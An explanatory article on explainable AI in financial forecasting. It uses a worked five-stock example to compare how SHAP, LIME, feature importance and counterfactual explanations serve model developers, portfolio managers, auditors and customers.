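# Who an explanation of a financial forecasting model is for, and how a portfolio manager's needs differ from a model developer's

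## What is there to explain about a financial forecast, and who asks?

A financial forecasting model is a program trained on past data to predict a number or probability, such as a stock's return next month, an index's future volatility, or the chance that a borrower will default. Investment firms use these models to choose securities, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit and on what terms. Many accurate models are too complicated for a person to follow. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for explaining their predictions.

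Several kinds of people ask for those reasons. They can all ask "why this forecast?", but they need different answers because they have different decisions to make. The model developer, meaning the data scientist or quantitative researcher who builds and repairs the model, must decide whether it needs changing. The portfolio manager, who chooses what to buy and sell and is accountable for the result, must decide whether to act on a forecast. An independent checker, such as a validator, auditor or supervisor, must decide whether the firm may keep using the model. A customer, such as a refused loan applicant, must decide what to do next.

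### From features to a forecast

A model's inputs are called features. A stock's features might include its return over the past six months, its price relative to earnings and its size, while a borrower's might include income, debts and missed payments. In training, the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases reasonably well. It can then forecast outcomes that nobody knows yet.

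In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) used 605,722 monthly observations of 4,683 US companies between 1994 and 2023. They gave their neural network 114 features of each firm and 123 indicators of the wider economy. On data from outside the training period, its forecasts accounted for 10.46% of the variation in annual returns, compared with 7.63% for an ordinary deep network used as a benchmark.

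That is a clear improvement, but the forecasts still miss about nine tenths of the variation. An explanation of a forecast therefore describes the model, not the market. If a model forecasts a 2% gain and the stock then drops 8%, the explanation of the forecast may still be correct. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) caution in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, that a machine-learning model only picks up correlations in its training data, so a reader who wants to know causes needs knowledge from elsewhere.

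### When the formula is enough, and when it is not

An invented model with four features shows what reading a formula means. It forecasts next month's return, in percent, as

forecast = 0.5 + 0.3 m6 + 0.3 m12 − 0.4 v + 0.2 e

Here m6 and m12 are momentum (the stock's return over the past six and twelve months), v is volatility (how widely its price has been swinging) and e is the earnings surprise (how far the latest reported earnings beat or missed expectations). All four are standardised, so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation across the market. Five stocks go in:

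| Stock | m6 | m12 | v | e | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.9 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.3 |

Each feature also averages zero over these five stocks, and the five forecasts average 0.5. That average is the baseline for comparing any single forecast.

Anyone comfortable with regression can understand this model from its formula. One more unit of volatility lowers the forecast by 0.4 percentage points, whatever the values of the other features. If the developer adds an interaction term between momentum and volatility, −0.2 × m6 × v, one more unit of six-month momentum changes the forecast by 0.3 − 0.2v. That is a gain of 0.7 points for a calm stock with v = −2, but a loss of 0.1 for stock A, with v = 2. The coefficient 0.3 is no longer enough to describe the effect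 of momentum, because that effect now depends on the stock's volatility.

Four features allow six such pairs, and 132 features allow 8,646, not counting triples or curved relationships. Real return models contain terms like these. *High-Dimensional Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) reports a model of stock returns in which the selection procedure kept only a small subset of firm characteristics, but the surviving terms included a square, a cube and several interactions, one of them between a stock's bid-ask spread and its industry's momentum. A patient reader could still work through that model on paper.

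Nobody could do so with the network that Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) trained on 132 characteristics per stock in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and its largest version has roughly a million parameters. It outputs portfolio weights rather than return forecasts, but the difficulty for a reader is the same. It also mixes in the features of other stocks, so a stock's weight can change from one month to the next even if its own features have not. Even the simplified linear version that Kelly and his co-authors built to aid understanding is a weighted sum of up to 132³, or about 2.3 million, three-way products of features.

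They had a reason to keep adding parameters. The Sharpe ratio of the resulting portfolio (its return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility) rose from 3.8 with about 100,000 parameters to 4.6 with about a million, on data the network had not trained on. A firm that sees such results will be tempted to use large networks instead of formulas that people can read.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

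A developer can either keep the model simple enough to read, or build a complicated one and apply a second method to explain it afterwards. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, uses the standard terms *ante-hoc* for the first approach and *post-hoc* for the second. Linear regressions, small decision trees and short lists of rules are ante-hoc. Neural networks and large collections of trees usually need a post-hoc method.

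Barredo Arrieta and his co-authors distinguish three levels at which a model can be simple enough to read. At the most demanding level, a person can work through the whole model in their head or on paper. At the next level, they can make sense of each input, parameter and calculation separately. At the lowest level, they can analyse mathematically how the procedure gets from data to output. The four-feature model above meets all three. A regression with four hundred obscure features would fail the first and probably the second, even though it is also linear.

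The two routes are less distinct than their labels suggest. Kim and his co-authors built their network in two stages. The first uses non-linear calculations to turn the features into estimates of nine variables that summarise what stock analysts think, such as revisions to earnings forecasts and the spread of opinion. The second is linear and turns those estimates into an expected return. A reader can follow the second stage and see, for instance, that a forecast is high because of the estimated revisions. The first stage remains opaque, which is why they call the network only partially interpretable. The nine estimates also capture only 24.21% of the variation in the real analyst variables on average, so a label such as "earnings revisions" tells a manager only roughly what the estimate measures. Still, the network beat its unconstrained benchmark, which is evidence against the common assumption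 that making a model readable always reduces its accuracy.

In *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024) count a complex network as interpretable whenever the explanatory information comes from the network itself, without a second method. This standard is generous, since a number taken from inside a network can still be hard to understand. More usefully here, they also observe that even a small linear model is a black box to anyone from whom its owner withholds the coefficients, so whether a person can understand a model depends partly on what they are allowed to see.

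### Local and global explanations

A *local explanation* is an account of one forecast, such as the 0.1 for stock A. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over a whole set of forecasts.

The most common global explanation is a ranking of features by importance. One method is to shuffle one feature's values among the cases, so that each stock receives another stock's volatility, for example, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss means the model relied heavily on that feature. Another method is to plot the average forecast while varying one feature and holding the rest fixed. Wilson's report includes a worked example of both kinds of output. James Tait, a researcher affiliated with the CFA Institute, trained a large collection of decision trees on 218 stocks over 100 months, using six valuation and size features. The price-to-earnings ratio ranked first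 on all three of the software's built-in importance measures.

Two of the other features, the price-to-sales ratio and enterprise value, produced flat lines in the averaged plots. Wilson takes this to mean that changing them has no effect on the forecasts, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If momentum entered the five-stock model only through the interaction −0.2 × m6 × v, its averaged line would also be flat, because volatility averages zero, while the forecasts for A and B would move in opposite directions. A global explanation based on that average would leave out how momentum affects the forecast for A, which someone holding A needs to know.

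Wilson also associates global explanation with readable models and developers, and local explanation with after-the-fact methods and end users. This works as a rough guide to current practice, but the distinctions are independent. Shuffling a feature's values is an after-the-fact method that gives a global explanation, and a developer investigating one absurd forecast needs a local explanation.

### SHAP values

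The local method that turns up most often in finance is SHAP, which credits each feature with a share of the gap between one forecast and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts at the baseline, with none of the case's features filled in, and then fills them in one at a time, recording how far the forecast moves at each step. If features interact, the size of a step depends on the order, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the SHAP value of feature i is

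φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the average forecast when only the features in S take the case's own values. The second bracket is the step that feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. The baseline plus all the SHAP values equals the forecast.

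For a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference, and the whole formula collapses to

φᵢ = coefficient of i × (value of i − average of i)

For stock A, six-month momentum contributes 0.3 × (1 − 0) = +0.3, and twelve-month momentum contributes the same. Volatility contributes −0.4 × (2 − 0) = −0.8, and the earnings surprise contributes 0.2 × (−1 − 0) = −0.2. These add up to −0.4, which lowers the forecast from the baseline of 0.5 to 0.1. The stock's high volatility more than cancels its good momentum.

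The independence assumption is questionable here, because twelve-month momentum includes the last six months, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.9 over the five stocks. Treating them as independent ties each feature's credit to its own coefficient. A version of SHAP that accounted for the correlation would split the credit differently, since filling in one measure would already reveal most of the other. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties they consider desirable, including that the shares add up to the forecast. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen how to treat the features not yet filled in.

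Interactions can also lead readers to think that a positive SHAP value means more of the feature would raise the forecast. With the extra term −0.2 × m6 × v in the model, A's forecast falls to −0.3. Filling in six-month momentum before volatility moves the forecast by +0.3, and filling it in afterwards moves it by −0.1, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.1. Yet at A's volatility, more momentum would lower the forecast. A positive SHAP value means only that the feature raised this forecast relative to the baseline, on average over the orders in which features are filled in.

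Exact calculation is infeasible for large models, since 132 features form more than 10³⁹ sets. Software estimates the values from a sample of sets or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. LIME, an alternative with a similar purpose, fits a small linear model to the large model's outputs for cases close to the one being explained and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

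### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who wants to know what would have had to be different for the model to give another output needs a *counterfactual explanation*. In Wilson's example from lending, the applicant would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

Suppose a fund buys only stocks that the original linear model forecasts at 0.5 or higher. Stock A would have qualified if its volatility had been 1 instead of 2, or if its earnings surprise had been +1 instead of −1. Both explanations are true, and the model does not determine which to give. People usually look for the smallest change, but they must then decide how to compare a unit of volatility with a unit of earnings surprise. The search can also take a great deal of computing when the model is big, as one of the finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur,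 2026) pointed out.

This form of explanation suits people who can change the model's inputs, such as a borrower who can pay down a debt. It is less useful to a portfolio manager, who cannot make a stock less volatile.

### Explainable to whom?

None of these definitions mentions an audience. Barredo Arrieta and his co-authors thought this was a mistake in the field's vocabulary. They began with the dictionary sense of an explanation, the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear, and noticed that which details to give and whether they make anything clear both depend on the audience. They therefore defined an AI system as explainable if, "given an audience", it supplies details or reasons that make its workings "clear or easy to understand" for that audience.

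The same model can be explainable to one person and not to another. Even linear regression, which counts as transparent by every technical criterion, may need charts and commentary for people without statistical training.

The definition does not require the reasons to describe what the model actually does, so an explanation can be clear but false. For example, an explanation that attributed stock A's low forecast to weak momentum would be easy to understand but wrong. The missing requirement is usually called *faithfulness*.

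Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, had already gone a step further by asking what the reader does with the information. For them a system is interpretable to the degree that a person gains information from it and "can make use of" that information. What counts as use depends on the person's role, and they list six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs.
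- Executors make the decisions that its outputs inform.
- Decision-subjects live with those decisions.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training.
- Examiners audit or investigate.

One person can hold several roles. In the loan scenario that Tomsett and his co-authors describe, the employee who talks to the applicant is the operator. The senior staff who set the lending policy are the executors, because the employee only passes on the result. The applicant is the decision-subject, and earlier applicants are the data-subjects. Creators and examiners need to see the system's internal workings as well as explanations of its outputs. Executors need the explanations, but Tomsett and his co-authors doubt that seeing the internal workings will make much difference to them unless they also operate the system.

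They called the scheme a first draft and based it on earlier literature and discussion of scenarios, without surveying anyone. None of the six scenarios involves investing, but the roles are easy to apply to it. A portfolio manager is an executor, and also an operator if they use the model directly. If the model is trained only on market data, nobody fills the data-subject role.

The financial job titles come from Wilson's report, which describes the responsibilities and needs of six groups, with customers divided into loan applicants and investors. The table below matches the six roles and Wilson's groups to the four audiences.

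| Audience | What the person has to decide | Role | Professional or customer group | Needs that Wilson lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether to change, retrain, release or withdraw the model | Creator | Data scientists and AI developers | Debugging, comparison of explanation methods, manageable computing cost |
| Portfolio manager | Whether to follow a forecast, and with how much money | Executor, often operator | Traders, investment analysts and portfolio managers | Reasons for a buy or sell signal, exposure to risk, speed |
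| Independent checker | Whether to approve, restrict or reject the model | Examiner | Regulators and compliance officers, internal auditors, risk management teams | Records, tests for bias, behaviour under stress |
| Customer | Whether to contest a decision, reapply, invest or leave | Decision-subject | Loan applicants, investors | Plain reasons, steps that would help, suitability of a recommendation |

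Some jobs do not fit the map neatly. Risk management teams check models, but by Wilson's account they also use the forecasts in underwriting, which makes them executors too. A single row groups high-frequency traders, who have milliseconds to act, with portfolio managers, who may have until the end of the month. Wilson inferred the needs from what each job involves and did not measure what helps people, so the map is a reasoned guess.

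Other work divides the question similarly. In *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, the developer inspects the data or the model's structure, the subject expert asks whether a prediction agrees with what the profession knows, and the person affected asks why the model made it and what could change it. ISO (2025), the international standards body, built its technical specification on explainability around stakeholders' objectives. Arsenault and his co-authors contrast the portfolio manager with the developer directly, and complain that the word "user" usually goes undefined in finance, where it could mean a data scientist, an auditor or a consumer.

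There is also a little direct testimony. Evite and her co-authors interviewed twenty people who work with AI in finance, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. One had built a credit-scoring model and presented its SHAP plots to the business team. "The business would not understand it", the developer recalled, because the team was used to regression coefficients. The developer then sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex relation to the score, and presented that instead. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that the person at the last step hears "no, because your balance is too low", and that explanations become more technical closer to the developers and auditors, who need the mechanics.

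## What does a model developer need from an explanation?

A developer wants an explanation mainly to find out what is wrong with a model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to work out why a model performed badly. They wanted to know which kinds of case it failed on, which features to add or drop, and when to collect more data. Several also worried about drift, in which the data a model receives in use no longer resemble the data it learned from.

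### Faults that show up across many forecasts

Suppose a coding mistake changes the coefficient on the earnings surprise in the five-stock model from 0.2 to −0.2. The forecast for stock E becomes −0.3 instead of 1.3. That forecast doesn't look odd by itself, and the SHAP values still add up correctly. In a network with a million parameters, the developer can't look up the coefficient and see the wrong sign. But if the developer plots each stock's earnings surprise against its SHAP value, the points slope downwards. A developer who expects good earnings news to help a stock will then start looking for the bug.

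Leaked future data are harder to catch. Companies announce their earnings weeks after a quarter ends. If a database records an earnings surprise under the last day of the quarter, the model trains on news that no investor had at the time. The usual test on new data does not reveal the leak, because those data contain it too. The developer's best clue may be a feature that ranks implausibly high, or a model far more accurate than any comparable one.

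A model can also fit noise, which means it learns a pattern that arose by chance in the training data. The feature used in that pattern then changes the forecasts without making them more accurate on new data.

All three faults concern the model's behaviour over many cases, so a developer needs global explanations. Arsenault and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can connect a global explanation to how the model was trained, and then improve the model by changing its set of features. They also think it is best to have both global and local explanations. In practice, a developer often starts with one absurd forecast and then checks whether the same fault affects others.

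A developer deciding whether to retrain also needs a global view. One data scientist quoted by Bhatt and colleagues could already measure how far each feature was drifting, but wanted to compare that with how much each feature mattered to the model. In the five-stock model, a one-unit rise in volatility across the market (on the scale used in training) lowers the average forecast by 0.4 points. The same drift in the earnings surprise changes it by only 0.2, so the drift in volatility deserves attention first.

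### Global importance in the five-stock model

One way to get a global explanation is to combine many local ones. These are the SHAP values for all five stocks in the original linear model, with the features treated as independent:

| Stock | m6 | m12 | v | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| C | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
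| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The positive and negative values in every column average to zero, so the usual summary averages their absolute values. By this measure, volatility matters most, at 0.48, followed by the two momentum features at 0.36 each and the earnings surprise at 0.32.

Without the signs, the ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers forecasts. Averaging also hides how a feature's influence is spread across the stocks. The earnings surprise ranks lowest, but half of its total comes from stock E, where it accounts for the whole gap between the forecast and the baseline. If the developer removed it, the model would have nothing to distinguish E from an average stock.

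### What moves a forecast and what makes it accurate

The ranking above does not take into account the stocks' actual returns. Suppose that over the month A returns 1.5%, B −0.5%, C 2.5%, D −1.5% and E 1.5%. The model's mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome) is 0.62. Forecasting the baseline of 0.5% for every stock would have given an error of 2.20, so the four features together reduced the error by 1.58.

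*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) divides the error among the features the way SHAP divides a forecast. It calls the result the performance-based Shapley value. Each time the calculation fills in a feature, it records the change in the error over the whole test period instead of the change in the forecast. In the SHAP formula, the error made with only the features in S replaces f(S).

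The order now matters even for a linear model, because squaring makes the features interact. Filling in volatility raises the error by 0.32 when it is filled in first, by 0.18 when it is filled in last, and by 0.25 on average over all orders.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Contribution to squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 0.48 | +0.25 |
| Six-month momentum | 0.36 | −0.86 |
| Twelve-month momentum | 0.36 | −0.81 |
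| Earnings surprise | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Total | | −1.58 |

Volatility moves the forecasts most and is the only feature that makes them worse overall. The model lowered its forecast for A because of A's high volatility and raised its forecast for B because of B's low volatility, but A did well and B did badly. This harm outweighed the improvement in the forecasts for C and D. Without volatility, the error would have been 0.44 instead of 0.62.

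One month of data on five stocks is too little to support conclusions about volatility, and a developer would want years of test data before dropping a feature. A high performance-based value also doesn't rule out a leak, because a leaked feature reduces the test error and will look useful until the model has to forecast without it.

Borup and colleagues applied their method to models that forecast US inflation from many predictors. They also proposed a score for how closely the ranking of features by influence on the model's predictions matches their ranking by contribution to accuracy. A low score is a sign to the developer that the model relies on features that do not improve its accuracy. An earlier version of *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* reported important discrepancies between the two rankings for inflation, and used simulations to examine whether overfitting,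 structural breaks in the economy or changes in the predictors' own volatility might explain them. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* examines the same question in credit scoring.

### Which features matter for US stock returns?

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) contains the best-known ranking of features for predicting stock returns. It compares models ranging from linear regressions to neural networks on nearly 30,000 US stocks between 1957 and 2016, with 94 characteristics per stock. To measure a characteristic's importance, the researchers set it to zero for every stock, left the rest of the trained model unchanged, and recorded how much less of the variation in returns the model explained. The rankings were largely similar across models. Recent price trends, such as momentum and short-term reversal, ranked highest, along with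 liquidity (how easily a stock trades) and measures of risk such as volatility.

They calculated this importance on the training data, so a feature could score well by fitting noise. Jo and Kim (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning* that importance measured this way overfits and offers little reliable guidance. They also found that microcaps, the smallest listed companies, dominate conventional models and inflate their returns with gains in stocks that are expensive to trade. When they judged each feature by its contribution to a portfolio on new data, some features had negative importance, and removing those improved risk-adjusted returns. A test of this pruning is fair only if the developer chooses the features using earlier data than the data used to score the result.

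In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) go beyond explaining forecast errors and measure how much each of a model's inputs contributes to the performance of the resulting portfolio. They trained a large collection of decision trees on 207 characteristics, leaving out the smallest companies. Each month from 1973 to 2021, they bought the stocks with the best forecasts and sold short those with the worst. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. To save computing time, they divided the characteristics into 20 groups and calculated a Shapley value for each group. Four groups (risk, earnings, momentum, and seasonal patterns in returns) accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 improvement. Three groups lowered the Sharpe ratio, including the one based on who owns the shares.

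The ranking of feature groups depends on the measure of success. Momentum added 4.5 percentage points a year to the average return, almost as much as the risk group. But it also made the portfolio more volatile and deepened its worst loss, so it ranked only fourth by Sharpe ratio. Valuation ratios added just 0.28 points of return but reduced volatility more than any other group. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before choosing which features to keep.

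Switching features off one at a time, as Gu, Kelly and Xiu did, takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that a shortcut of this kind often gave substantially different answers for their portfolio. The five-stock model gives an idea of why. Switching off each feature separately and adding up the changes in error accounts for only 1.40 of the 1.58, because part of the benefit comes from combinations of features. This method also reverses the order of the two momentum features.

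Feature rankings also leave out choices that may matter more than any feature, such as what the model is trained to predict. The portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 1.80 came from a model trained to predict which fifth of the market a stock's return would fall into. A model trained to predict the return itself, with the same 207 characteristics and the same type of algorithm, produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.71, and no group of features made a difference that large.

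### Importance that changes with the market

The averages over 49 years conceal a large change. Up to the end of 2002, the portfolio built by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had a Sharpe ratio of 2.38, and from 2003 it had one of 0.95. The contributions of several groups fell sharply:

| Group | Contribution to Sharpe ratio, 1973–2002 | Contribution, 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.60 | 0.04 |
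| Earnings | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Momentum | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Seasonal momentum | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Investment | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In the later period, 11 of the 20 groups lowered the Sharpe ratio. This may be partly because investors read the academic studies and traded on the patterns until they disappeared.

This matters for the decision to retrain, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues already retrained the model every month on the latest thirteen years of data. A feature that stopped working in 2003 would still have had years of good results in that window. A developer who saw the contributions change might do better to shorten the window or drop the group of features than to run the same training again. But a shorter window leaves less data to learn from, and a few bad years do not prove that a feature has stopped working for good.

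The direction of an effect can also change. In their survey of methods, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) give the example of a value factor (how cheap a stock is relative to its accounts) that raises a network's forecasts during a recovery but has no effect, or a negative one, when trading becomes difficult. A single ranking for the whole period would mix the two effects. They recommend tracking explanations over time and treating a change in them as a possible sign that the economy has changed.

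A developer can also ask which past periods a forecast relies on. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) shows how to write a forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes, with larger weights on periods that resemble the present. If an inflation forecast depends mostly on the 1970s, the developer can consider whether the comparison makes sense, which is easier than judging a hundred small feature contributions. The method suits economic forecasting, where there are many features and few past periods. According to the paper, it is not useful for large cross-sectional datasets, so it would do little to explain a model of thousands of stocks.

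### Correlated features

A data scientist interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wondered whether five features might work as well as sixty. An importance ranking cannot answer that question when features overlap, as the two momentum measures do. If the developer deletes six-month momentum from the five-stock model and leaves the other coefficients alone, the forecasts change by 0.42 points on average (as a root mean square). If the developer also refits the other three coefficients to match the old forecasts as closely as possible, the coefficient on twelve-month momentum doubles to about 0.60, and the forecasts change by only 0.14 points. The model therefore works almost as well without six-month momentum, even though that feature ranks joint second in importance. The developer can only find out whether a feature is redundant by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results.

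Correlation also makes the methods less reliable. Shuffling a feature, or filling in some features and not others, creates combinations that hardly ever occur. *A Hypothesis on Good Practices for AI-based Systems for Financial Time Series* (Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder, 2023) gives the example of a model of apartment prices, which SHAP might test on an apartment of 70,000 square feet with two and a half rooms. Nothing like it was in the model's training data, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, but it still enters the explanation. In the five-stock case, shuffling might give stock C, which has a six-month momentum of 2, stock B's twelve-month momentum of −2.

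Accumulated local effects, one of the remedies that García-García and colleagues describe, avoid most of these impossible cases. The method divides a feature's range into small intervals. For each interval, it takes only the stocks whose values fall within it, changes each value from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the resulting changes in the forecast. Adding up those averages from one interval to the next gives a curve for the feature's effect. Because each stock's value changes only a little, it remains plausible alongside the stock's other features.

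### One variable split over many lags

Models of volatility or inflation usually take several past values of each variable, called lags, as inputs. A model with ten economic series and twelve monthly lags of each has 120 inputs. Standard SHAP treats every lag as a separate feature, which creates about 10³⁶ possible sets of features and splits the explanation of each series across its twelve lags.

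Suppose last month's interest rate has a SHAP value of +0.30 and the rate from the month before has −0.28. In a ranking by absolute value, each would be above a feature with a steady +0.10. But the model is mostly responding to the change in the rate, which was small, and the two lags together add only 0.02 to the forecast.

García-García and colleagues describe two adaptations. Vector SHAP treats all the lags of one variable as a single feature and fills them in together, which reduces the 120 inputs to ten and the number of sets to 1,024. In forecasts of stock index volatility, it gave consistent rankings across North America, Europe and Asia with much less computing. WindowSHAP groups the inputs by time, so all the values from the same week, for example, count as one feature. A developer could use it to see whether a forecast of a government default reflects a year of gradual decline or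 a shock in the past few days.

Grouping a variable's lags into one total can hide the faults a developer is looking for. For example, if a statistics office publishes a figure six weeks late and the database ignores the delay, only the most recent lag contains leaked data, and the total might look normal. It makes sense to start with the totals and then examine the individual lags of any variable that looks suspicious.

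### How developers have used these tools

For the main part of their study, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at about twenty organisations on how they used explanations. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users, and they mostly used explanations to debug models before release. The interviews took place before 2020, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, still describes debugging and model development as the main uses across fields.

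None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using global explanations in a deployed system, which seems to contradict the case for them. Part of the conflict comes from the definition. The study set out to examine local methods, and it defined global ones as attempts to explain the model as a whole, such as building a simpler model that imitates it. An engineer who looks through hundreds of SHAP explanations for a pattern is using local explanations to understand the model's overall behavior. The finding does suggest that developers often build their overall picture from individual cases, which is slow and depends on which cases they happen to look at.

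The engineers generally judged explanations by whether they agreed with expert opinion. This helps catch effects with the wrong sign, but it can miss leaked data. Any analyst would expect earnings surprises to predict returns, so a leaked earnings surprise at the top of the ranking may seem to confirm that the model works.

Developers can also misread explanations such as SHAP plots, despite their technical training. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. It found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could correctly describe what the charts showed.

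Different methods may also explain the same forecast differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

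One of the measures in the study is the share of features that appear in both methods' lists of the top k. Another also checks whether the signs match. The five-stock model with the interaction term −0.2 × m6 × v shows how explanations can pass one test and fail the other. For stock A, a LIME model fitted very close to the stock would recover the slopes of the forecast there:

| Feature | SHAP value for A | Local slope at A (LIME) |
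|---|---|---|
| Six-month momentum | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Twelve-month momentum | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Volatility | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Earnings surprise | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Both methods rank volatility first and twelve-month momentum second. They give opposite signs for the other two features, and both are right. For earnings surprise, the SHAP value is negative because A's surprise was below average, which lowered its forecast, while the slope is positive because a better surprise would have raised it.

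Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Nearly all knew that the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between methods, but 19 counted opposite signs as a disagreement. Some of the conflicts they saw may have been of this harmless kind. Others come from sampling error or unrealistic test cases, and those mean that at least one explanation is unreliable.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less, with the developer controlling how much weight agreement gets. This could spare a team some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods that rely on the same impossible test cases can make the same mistake. A developer who wants to know which explanation to believe can try both methods on a small model with a known formula, or change the disputed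 feature and see how the forecast responds.

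## What does a portfolio manager need that a developer does not?

A portfolio manager who doubts a forecast can follow it, ignore it or put less money behind it, but can't repair the model as a developer can. The manager usually has to choose before the next trading date. Arsenault and colleagues base their comparison on this difference. Their example is a manager who uses a model's output to help run a portfolio and wants to know whether to trust it or whether the model has made a mistake. They suggest giving this manager a confidence score, the importance of each feature for the forecast in question, and features grouped into themes such as momentum or volatility. The manager may not need global feature importance, which they assign to the developer.

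They base the whole argument on the example and use no data from real managers. The five-stock model is small enough to test each suggestion by hand.

### The reasons for one forecast

In the developer's global ranking, volatility came first and the earnings surprise last. A manager who used that ranking to examine the forecast of 1.3% for stock E would start with E's volatility and momentum, which are both exactly average and contribute nothing to the forecast. The SHAP values for E show that the earnings surprise accounts for the entire 0.8 percentage points above the baseline.

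The manager now has one number to check. The company may have beaten expectations because it sold its headquarters, in which case the profit won't recur and the manager has good reason to discount the forecast. Or the data supplier may have misplaced a decimal point, making the true surprise 0.4 instead of 4, which would cut the forecast to 0.58%. A developer would rarely look into one company's accounts unless the same error seemed likely to affect many others. The manager also knows to watch the next quarterly report after buying, because it will replace the figure that the whole case for E depends on.

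Local importance helps less when the manager's only reason to doubt a forecast is an opinion. A manager who follows forecasts only when the reasons match their own view will mostly buy what they would have bought anyway. An unfamiliar reason may be a mistake or a pattern the manager has missed, and SHAP values don't show which it is. In the headquarters sale, by contrast, the manager knows a relevant fact that the model's inputs leave out.

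### Features grouped into themes

Arsenault and colleagues give two reasons for grouping features. Some features have no financial meaning because a developer constructed them mathematically from other data. A list of features is also no use to a manager if many of them have similar importance. In a model with 132 features, the largest single contribution may be a small fraction of the total.

Adding the two momentum features together gives each stock three reasons instead of four:

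| Stock | Momentum | Volatility | Earnings | Forecast minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| C | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| D | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 | |

Momentum ranks first in the theme totals, at 0.72, well above volatility at 0.48, though the model hasn't changed. Volatility led the earlier ranking only because the developer had measured momentum in two ways and volatility in one. If the developer had used six similar momentum measures, each with a coefficient of 0.1, each would have scored about 0.12 and they would have filled the bottom of the list. A manager has no reason to care how many measures the developer used for each theme, so the theme totals are the better guide to what drives the forecasts.

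Grouping also hides contributions that cancel out. A stock that crashed early in the year and then rebounded might have a six-month momentum of +2 and a twelve-month momentum of −2. Its momentum contributions would be +0.6 and −0.6, so the theme total would be zero, the same as for stock E, whose price has done nothing unusual. A manager would want to know which of the two they were buying. One remedy is to show the totals first and let the manager open any theme to see the individual contributions.

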